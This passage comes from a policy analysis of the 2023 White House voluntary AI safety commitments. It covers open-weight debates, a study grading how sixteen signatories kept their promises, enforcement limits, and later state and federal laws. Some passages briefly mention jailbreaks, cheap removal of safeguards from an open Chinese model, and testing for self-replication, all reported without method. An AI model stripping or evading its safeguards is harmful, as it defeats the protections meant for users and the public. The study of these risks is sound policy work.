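The commitments neither encourage nor forbid open release. As Ee and O'Brien noted, the first seven companies disagreed about it. Fortune (2023), reporting on Llama 2, named OpenAI among the critics of open release, while Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was supplying cloud services for the model. A text that all seven could accept had to take no position on open release.

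A less friendly reading is that the commitments made secrecy the standard for responsible companies. Signatories promised to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", and the White House did not mention any benefit of publishing them. On this view, a cautious customer or official would conclude that good developers keep their weights secret and that publishing them is risky.

The wording fits a neutral reading better. The White House limited the duty to unreleased weights, and Stability AI, which was known for publishing its models, agreed to the same paragraph in September. But the protection for open developers depends on the word "unreleased", and a legislator who copied the paragraph without it would have written something close to a ban on publishing weights.

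### What did open developers and their critics say in 2023?

Members of Congress were already arguing about open models weeks before the White House announced the commitments. In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed LLaMA's risks and what it had done to prevent abuse. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes their statement that open models, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors". The senators were worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment.

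Adam Thierer called the senators' letter to Meta a threat to open source. In comments in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, he said officials were nervous about software that was hard to control, while companies with closed products saw "a form of competition that they would rather just see go away". The letter is poor evidence of what companies wanted, because senators wrote it and did so publicly. But the interests Thierer described do overlap, since a rule against open release would also remove a cheap alternative to the leading firms' products.

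Two witnesses debated the problem at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 22 June. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, recommended mandatory red-teaming before anyone published the largest models. Otherwise, he said, "we unleash this thing into the world and we're unable to take it back". Delangue replied that with more secrecy "we actually slow down more the United States than China". Representative Ted Lieu, who said he generally supported open source, asked how the country could stay ahead if its competitors could copy everything. Delangue answered that openly published research, including the work behind ChatGPT, had produced the American lead.

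Delangue conceded in his written testimony that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", and argued that a fully closed one can hide illegal or harmful data from researchers and auditors. He wanted safeguards such as documentation, restricted access to sensitive models, content moderation and licences that prohibit some uses. In September 2023 Hugging Face told a committee of the British House of Lords that a fully open model "can foster broader research but risks misuse". It also asked the government to consult open-source developers when designing exemptions.

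Matheny and Delangue were closer than the public quarrel suggested. Matheny wanted tests for the largest models, and Delangue accepted that every system needs some safeguards. They differed over whether a developer should have to pass a test before publishing its model weights. The commitments did not settle that question because they set no pass mark.

### The Commerce Department's study

In his October 2023 executive order, Biden asked the Commerce Department to study the benefits and risks of powerful models with publicly available weights, and to recommend what the government should do about them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on communications policy, ran the study and invited public comments in early 2024. This gave open developers a formal chance to object, which they had lacked in the July 2023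 negotiations. Hugging Face responded in March 2024.

Meta presented itself as a moderate. "We are not dogmatic in our approach," Meta (2024) wrote, adding that its licence banned a range of harmful uses and that it had sometimes withheld tools because the risks were too high. This position is consistent with the fact sheet's sentence about considering security risks, and it left Meta free to decide case by case.

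NTIA organised its analysis around marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. If an open model explains how to make a poison but a search engine finds the same instructions in a minute, the marginal risk is small, even though the information is dangerous. The marginal risk would be much larger if the model could correct a beginner's mistakes in a way that no other tool could.

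In July 2024, the agency reported that it had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to collect more evidence, decide in advance which signs of danger would matter, and act if those signs appeared. The Associated Press summed up the advice as no restrictions "for now at least" (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*).

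The study is evidence against the fear that the commitments would lead the same administration to restrict open models. Officials who had praised the companies for protecting their weights concluded a year later that other developers could keep publishing theirs. The Trump administration has also been permissive, and its 2026 framework exempts open-weight models, according to SmarterX.

### Did open-weight development suffer?

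The commitments did not stop three of the signatories from publishing model weights. Google released its Gemma models in February 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 that July, and in August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

Meta later began to mix open releases with closed ones, and did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its most advanced model. In July 2026, Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* argued that the cost of frontier models made closed weights increasingly inevitable, because investors would not earn the returns they wanted from a free product. The article also said Meta was unlikely to open its Muse Spark models soon.

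*Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 August that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Nolan suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Competition and money seem to explain Meta's changes of direction better than the commitments it signed in 2023.

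The most striking growth was in China. *Outside the U.S. and Europe, the momentum of China's open source AI* (Kahn, 2025) described Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen gaining ground in many parts of the world. By 2026 they were also popular in the United States. On 20 November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of them. They found that companies were adopting the models because they were inexpensive, easy to customise and performed near the frontier, and that no American open-weight model offered a competitive combination of price and performance.

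The investigation produced unusually detailed figures, which appear in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026):

| Company | Use of Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls |
| DoorDash | Deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run; replacing one of them could take six months |
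| Anysphere | Built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot AI |

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending data would miss most of this use. Anysphere's use became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. These three cases show that open weights can support large commercial services and that a company can build a flagship product without training a model from scratch. They do not show how common such models are across the economy, because the committees chose which companies to investigate.

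The same investigation strengthened the case of those who fear misuse. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It performed about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. NTIA had asked for this kind of evidence in 2024, when there was much less of it.

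Most of the industry nevertheless defended open weights. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signers conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signers and read the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open models.

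Ten of the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments signed the letter, as did EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never sought to ban open weights. He preferred limits on chip exports to China and penalties for foreign developers that train on the outputs of Western models.

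In September, Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House chairmen's twelve recommendations included a national open-weight initiative, Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

Open-weight development did not collapse, but American open-weight developers fell behind Chinese ones in price and performance. A critic of the commitments might have predicted roughly this, but it is impossible to measure how much the commitments contributed. Comparing signatories with other American developers would miss most of the predicted harm, because a law or industry custom hostile to open weights would affect both groups. Comparing American with Chinese developers would mix that harm with the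 effects of Chinese subsidies, American chip controls and the copying of American models' outputs that the House chairmen allege. Comparing the years before and after July 2023 has a similar problem, because ChatGPT had transformed demand for AI only months earlier.

If a developer said it had cancelled a release because of the commitments, that would be stronger evidence of harm than any adoption figure. The July 2026 letter was an obvious place for open developers to complain about the commitments, but it does not mention them.

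## Did the signatories keep their promises, and did company size matter?

The signatories kept some of their promises. Based on public evidence, the six leading AI developers kept far more of them than the other ten companies. Size alone explains much less of the variation than whether a company was a leading developer. When Wang and colleagues graded all sixteen, two young companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, came first and second, while Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last.

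### How the grading worked

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies on 30 indicators, each worth one point, for a total of 480 scores. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They collected blog posts, technical reports and policies, then used the AI search tool Perplexity to look for more and read what it found.

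A zero means there was too little public evidence of the work, though the company may still have done it. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores; two people scoring at random would agree on about half. The whole team then discussed the 117 disagreements, about seven per company. With that many disagreements, a gap of one or two points between two companies means very little.

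### The scores

| Company | Signed | Score | Score without automatic points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| Google | July 2023 | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53.3% | 46.2% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50.0% | 42.3% |
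| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 46.7% | 30.4% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43.3% | 34.6% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40.0% | 30.8% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 36.7% | 26.9% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The average is 53.3%. Wang and colleagues gave companies full marks where they thought a promise did not apply, so eight companies whose main models produce no images or audio got all four watermarking points. The last column leaves points awarded this way out of both the company's total and the maximum.

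Watermarking was the best-kept commitment, with an average score of 92.2%, but half the companies had nothing to watermark. Among the eight that did, the average was about 84%. The commitment to secure model weights was the worst kept. Anthropic was the only company to indicate that it had an insider-threat programme. Meta said it intended to set one up but gave no evidence that it had.

Two other points mean little. Every company earned the one for joining a forum, because all sixteen belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, and the one for describing what its models could do, which is ordinary marketing. By contrast, no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the one for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

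### Figures that disagree

Some of the study's printed figures conflict, mostly because Palantir is scored in two ways. In the main text, Wang and colleagues give Palantir 36.7% overall and zero for weight security. In their tables, they give it 46.7% overall and full marks for weight security, reasoning that it is not a frontier model developer. The paper reports both resulting averages for weight security, 17% with the first score and 22.9% with the second.

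Scale AI's score also varies, from 36.7% in the text to 40% in the summary chart. The chart includes a point for sharing safety information with other companies, but the detailed table for Scale AI does not, because the company's partnerships were commercial.

The scores above follow the summary chart, which totals 256 out of 480 points, an average of 53.3%. Removing the four disputed points would lower the average to 52.5%, but no company would cross the wide gap between Amazon and Meta, at 66.7%, and IBM, at 53.3%.

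### Were the commitments harder for smaller companies?

The first round of signatories averaged 69.0% and the second 44.6%, a gap of about 24 percentage points that grows to about 30 without the automatic points. At first sight, this gap supports the complaint that the leading firms had agreed to terms that suited them.

But the second round included both startups and some very large corporations, so comparing the rounds doesn't show whether size mattered. Regrouping the scores separates company size from signing round. The first group below is the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which are also the six highest scorers. The four smaller developers are Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI. Inflection was well funded when it signed, but Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

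| Commitment | All sixteen | Six leading developers | Six other large companies | Four smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 11% | 25% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 83% | 33% | 38% |
| Weight security | 23% | 44% | 17% | 0% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 75% | 8% | 13% |
| Watermarking | 92% | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Public reports | 64% | 81% | 55% | 54% |
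| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 46% | 38% |
| Social problems and training | 35% | 50% | 39% | 8% |
| All indicators | 53% | 74% | 42% | 39% |

The leading developers scored far higher than the other two groups, which were only about three points apart. The smaller developers did slightly better than the other large companies on red-teaming and information sharing. They scored zero on weight security, but the other large companies' 17% came entirely from points Palantir received automatically.

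Apple pulls the large companies' average down. Without it, they average 47%, eight percentage points above the smaller developers, a difference of about two and a half indicators out of 30. This could be a real effect of size, but it could easily be noise, because one group has four companies and the other five, and there were seven initial disagreements per company.

The scores can't settle the argument about fixed compliance costs, because none of the sixteen companies was very small. The leading group had both the most advanced models and plenty of money, and the study gives no way to separate their effects on the scores.

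### What explains the gap?

Money matters most clearly for the last commitment. Amazon, Adobe, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce earned the point for educating students and workers. IBM was training two million people in AI, and Adobe had launched an initiative for 30 million learners. No smaller developer earned this point, and neither did Anthropic. Cohere ran a scholars programme and an online course, but Wang and colleagues judged both to be for people with technical backgrounds. Being unable to afford a global training programme probably doesn't make a startup much more dangerous, so this point is a poor measure of safety.

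Money explains less about how companies did on the technical promises. IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce could easily have afforded a bounty program for flaws in their models, but none of them earned a point for having one. Inflection earned a point with a small pilot open only to invited researchers.

A better explanation is how well the commitments fit a company's business. A company that trains the most capable models and sells them to the public already has reasons to test them and protect their weights. Scale AI, which mostly serves other developers, had red-teamed GPT-4 for OpenAI but got no point for internal red-teaming because it did not describe red-teaming its own product, Donovan.

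The scoring also favoured developers of very capable models. To earn the point for covering the listed risks, a company had to test for all five, including self-replication. The second-round companies had promised these tests only where they were relevant to the model. Cohere, IBM and Nvidia published safety evaluations but lost the point because their evaluations did not cover risks such as chemical and biological weapons. Those tests may have been irrelevant to some of their models, in which case the companies lost the point for omitting tests they had not promised.

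Wang and colleagues graded each company on its flagship model, whether or not the scope clause in the July text covered it. For Microsoft, they used Phi-4, a deliberately small model that may not have been in scope. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company broke its promises.

Time since signing explains little of the difference in scores, except perhaps for Apple. The first group of companies signed less than two months before the second, and both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring ended, while Apple had only five. Apple had said, for example, that it would label AI-generated images in their metadata, but had not yet shown that it was doing so.

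Disclosure habits matter more. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to other companies, but neither made clear that it used them to protect its own models, so both scored zero for weight security. Cohere gave access to its cloud infrastructure only to employees who needed it, but it did not mention model weights and also scored zero. A large company with a policy team can write documents that match the wording of a pledge, while a startup may do similar work and never write it up.

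Membership of the Forum explains a small part of the leaders' advantage. It earned each member two points for sharing information, and most smaller developers could not join. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and everyone else falls from 34 percentage points to 30. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced in 2026 that it would share information with a wider range of outsiders, which could help smaller developers more than any of these points did.

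The best evidence that help makes the commitments easier to keep comes from red-teaming. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned a single red-teaming point, for taking part in the public test at DEF CON. The shared event gave them outside testing that they did not have to organise alone. But it took place in August 2023, a month before they signed, and before Cohere and Stability AI released the models that Wang and colleagues used to grade them.

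Other points also reward work that came before the pledge. The evidence for two of Meta's points, a climate partnership and a free course, dates from 2022, and the evidence for Salesforce's point on protecting children is a task force documented in 2019. Because the scores measure what companies were doing by the end of 2024, they do not show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report this.

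### Did other reviewers agree?

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven first-round companies what they had done in the year since signing. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the article, Heikkilä found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reports. Merve Hickok, an AI policy expert at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that there were "some good practices towards their own products". But the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights, according to the University of Michigan School of Information.

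Heikkilä relied on what companies chose to tell a journalist, while Wang and colleagues relied on what companies chose to publish. Neither could inspect a company's security or watch a test. Heikkilä's article also offers almost no evidence about smaller developers, because Heikkilä contacted only the first-round companies.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, another first-anniversary review, drew mainly on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. The bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta confirmed it had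 no specific test for this but said it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which might be a precursor.

Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them. If Stein-Perlman was right, OpenAI's score would fall to 80%, the same as Anthropic's. Two careful readers disagreed about one of the easiest promises to check, which suggests that the other scores also depend heavily on judgement.

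Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the newspaper. But the commitments set no minimum time for testing, so a rushed test could still satisfy them. A yes-or-no indicator has the same limitation, since a week of testing gets the same score as six months.

Miller's *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (November 2024) reported that the companies said they were working to fulfil the commitments, while some of their former employees and board members were warning lawmakers.

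More recent evidence is less direct. According to *They asked for regulation*, a critical blog post from ControlPlane Labs, average scores in Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 41 out of 100 in a year. The share of companies that submitted their own reports fell from 74% to 30%. The index measures openness about data, computing and use as well as safety, so it is not a test of the commitments. Part of the fall may also reflect changes made in 2025, when the index's researchers revised some questions and added companies that had never signed, such as xAI and DeepSeek. But if signatories now publish less, a repeat of Wang and colleagues' study would probably score them lower even if their conduct had not changed.

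### What could make a company keep its word?

In 2023, administration officials spoke of using "every lever" to enforce the commitments, but the text provided for neither monitoring nor penalties. When MIT Technology Review asked about the first year, the White House said it was "grateful for the progress leading companies have made", according to an excerpt of the magazine's article posted to an online forum as *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*.

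Wang and colleagues propose that six months after making a pledge, signatories publish a report on what they did about each promise. Such reports would have answered many of the researchers' questions. But writing one would take a small company nearly as much work as a large company, so a short standard form would suit smaller companies better than a long report.

The most plausible legal route is the FTC's power to act against deceptive business practices. To win a case, the agency normally has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company is free not to promise outside testing, but it may break the law if it advertises such testing and does none.

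The agency has used this power on voluntary programmes before. In January 2014 it announced settlements with twelve companies, including three American football teams, that had falsely claimed to be current participants in Safe Harbor, an optional privacy programme agreed between the United States and the European Union. Those cases were easy because the government kept a list of participants and the companies' certifications had lapsed.

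Most of the AI commitments would be much harder to enforce. If a company had promised only to "prioritize research" on societal risks, it could cite almost any research budget in its defence. It could also argue that it made its promises to the president and that customers never relied on them, so claims on its own website or in its sales material would be better evidence. The FTC would have a clear false statement if a signatory told customers that independent experts test every major release and then released a model that no outsider had tested.

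Even if the FTC won a case, it might get only an order at first, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. The greater risk for the company is a fine for later breaking the order. Facebook agreed to an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the AI commitments under President Biden or President Trump. It also has less encouragement to do so under Trump, whose July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer-protection laws, but the commitments' vague wording would be an obstacle for them too.

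This kind of enforcement gives companies a reason to be vague about their safety work, because the more precisely they describe it, the more claims a regulator can test. A company that publishes nothing gets a low score from researchers but runs little risk of a deception case. The incentive is especially strong for a startup without lawyers to check every sentence, so the companies that most need to win customers' trust may find it riskiest to explain what they do.

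Competition can also weaken an unenforced promise. David Evan Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, told a Senate hearing about Facebook's 2018 decision to show users fewer viral videos. TikTok took the audience, and Meta later copied TikTok's format to win it back. When one company tries to be responsible, Harris argued, "another, less responsible one steps in to fill the void". He called the White House commitments positive steps but "not enough".

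If Harris is right, a pledge hurts the companies that keep it and helps competitors that never signed, which is the opposite of what smaller developers feared in 2023. But his example comes from social media, and none of the reviews of the AI commitments identifies a signatory that lost business by keeping one of them. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which reviewed a separate pledge by 27 companies, also concluded that voluntary commitments were "no substitute for enforceable regulations and external oversight".

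### Do the companies still consider themselves bound?

The change of administration in January 2025 did not cancel the commitments, because only the companies that had made them could withdraw them. The officials who had negotiated them left office, and the documents moved from the White House website to the Biden White House archive, as happens with every president's pages.

In early March 2025, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported the deletion and the response of Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who said the company still intended to honour the commitments. No document required Anthropic to keep the text online or to tell anyone about its removal.

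By 28 August 2025, Anthropic was again listing the commitments, fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments on its Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its safety practices. The page described the company's testing, security and reports at length. Under each heading, it listed the pledges that the work was meant to serve, such as an international code agreed by the G7 countries, but never the 2023 White House commitments.

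This makes the page less useful for checking these promises. Wang and colleagues had praised an earlier version for matching each commitment to what the company had done. Much of the work still overlaps with the White House text, including outside red-teaming, bug bounties and public reports on new models. In its July 2026 update, Anthropic also said it was still working with the government's AI testing body, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That cooperation, which continued after the change of president, had earned Anthropic one of the rarest points in the study.

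A company can change its own safety promises unilaterally, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in September 2023, had said that Anthropic would pause training and deployment if its models' abilities outpaced its safety controls. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the unconditional promise and left the decision to pause to its own discretion, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026). The policy is separate from the White House commitments, but Anthropic would decide how to interpret both.

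The other signatories' position is less clear. Wang and colleagues name eight companies that had published statements about their conduct under the commitments: the seven from the first round and Salesforce. Some companies overstated what they had done. Meta, for example, counted documents about its models as information sharing, although they were already public. Most of the statements date from 2023 or 2024, so they are weak evidence of what the companies think now.

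Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI are not among the eight. Signatories do not have to disclose whether they still follow the commitments, so these three companies' silence does not show whether they do.

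## Did the commitments become law, and did that law bind smaller developers?

Parts of the commitments became law, first in a federal order and later in California. New York and the European Union adopted similar rules. But most of these rules apply only to models trained with enormous computing power, so a typical startup has no obligations under them. The main exceptions are the EU's basic documentation rules and some laws on labelling AI-generated content.

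Lawmakers measure training in operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. The most common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.4 million.

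### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 made companies report to the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe their plans, disclose who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests. The threshold was lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. The order set no minimum standard for the test results and gave officials no power to block a release.

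When the White House announced the order, it said the order built on the commitments. The tests also covered several of the same dangers, including biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. The main difference was that signatories had promised to publish reports on their models, while the order required private reports to the government.

Hardly any developer had a model large enough to meet the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As of June 2024, the most advanced models had used only about a tenth of that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of a state bill with the same threshold. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports routine, but never finished it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

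### The investors' letter

Four days after Biden signed the order, investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent him a letter objecting to it. Several startup founders and AI researchers also signed the letter, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They argued that the order defined "dual-use foundation models" so broadly that the term could come to cover much of the industry, and that small companies would struggle with reporting duties designed for large ones. They also defended open source as a protection against monopoly.

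Their concern about the definition was reasonable. It covered general models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks. The largest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters. But the reporting duty also depended on the computing threshold, and Llama 2 was far below it. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) in the training data. Meta used two trillion tokens, so training the largest Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

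The letter therefore makes more sense as a warning about what might come next. The 10²⁶ figure was provisional, and the Commerce Department could have lowered it but never did.

LeCun's signature also complicates the theory that the leading firms wanted their promises to bind everyone, because his employer, Meta, had made those promises. Trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta criticised the order too.

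### California's vetoed bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, in February 2024. The legal blog Inside Global Tech noted that the bill drew on concepts from Biden's order, so its link to the commitments is documented but indirect.

An early version of California's SB 1047 came close to what the critics had predicted, because it would have made the leading firms' practices binding on their competitors. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), developers of covered models would have had to follow "industry best practices", including the testing procedures of companies with comparable models. The bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, so it could have applied to a small developer with an efficient training method.

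By June, lawmakers had replaced the performance test with a cost test. The bill now covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $42 million at the rates above, would also be responsible for the result. The Assembly committee's summary of the bill no longer included the duty to follow industry practice.

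The remaining requirements were still much heavier than the commitments. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down, outside audits from 2028 and a system for reporting incidents within 72 hours. The shutdown rule alarmed open-source developers, who can't switch off other people's copies of a model, so the committee limited the rule to copies under the developer's control. The bill also reserved one of five seats on a supervisory board for the open-source community, which was more formal representation than the White House had offered in 2023.

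The Assembly committee defended SB 1047's risk assessments partly by saying that they resembled procedures "these developers already claim to implement". A law that requires what the leading firms already do places little burden on them. But Meta, which had promised to test its models, fought the bill, saying it would "stifle AI development in California" and break with the state's open-source tradition (CalMatters, 2024).

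The bill passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. One of his objections was almost the opposite of the critics': the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although "smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill based partly on their report. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates two groups of developers.

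Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". When releasing a new model, a frontier developer must publish seven basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and a way to contact the company. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It may not mislead people about catastrophic risks or retaliate against whistleblowers.

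A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments for each new model, and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. If it breaks the rules, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Frontier developers with less revenue have reporting duties but don't face this fine for ignoring them.

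The critics' best evidence is *What They Are Saying*, a press release in which Senator Scott Wiener's office said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments on safety testing and security, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". All four had signed the White House commitments, but they had also made later pledges elsewhere, and the release does not specify which ones it means. Bruce Reed, who had worked on AI as Biden's deputy chief of staff, praised the bill in the same release.

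The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives a different account of the bill's origins. It names SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the experts' report as the bill's inspirations, and does not mention the White House. The two accounts are compatible, since the leading firms' promises could have shaped the practices that the experts studied, but they support only a loose connection between those promises and the bill.

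The legislators meant to spare smaller developers. They wrote that they wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and during the bill's passage they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objected to this. They told the Assembly committee that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size", and pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built an influential model with a small organisation. This is the closest the legislative record comes to showing established firms asking for rules that would also bind small ones. But the groups opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, so they may equally have been arguing against the bill itself. The experts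 Newsom had consulted, who had no such commercial interest, also warned against thresholds based on company size.

Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", which again suggests that the bill would add little work for those companies. But Anthropic also praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which a firm trying to burden startups would have had little reason to do.

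### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would change it. She thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law.

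New York now has the same $500 million revenue test for its strictest duties. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so in December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. New York's financial regulator will have broad power to write further rules under it.

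### Washington against the states

The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on them into a budget bill in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

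In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would override state laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI firms, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block models would be closer to the licensing that startups feared in 2023 than anything in the state laws. How many small developers it affected would depend on its threshold.

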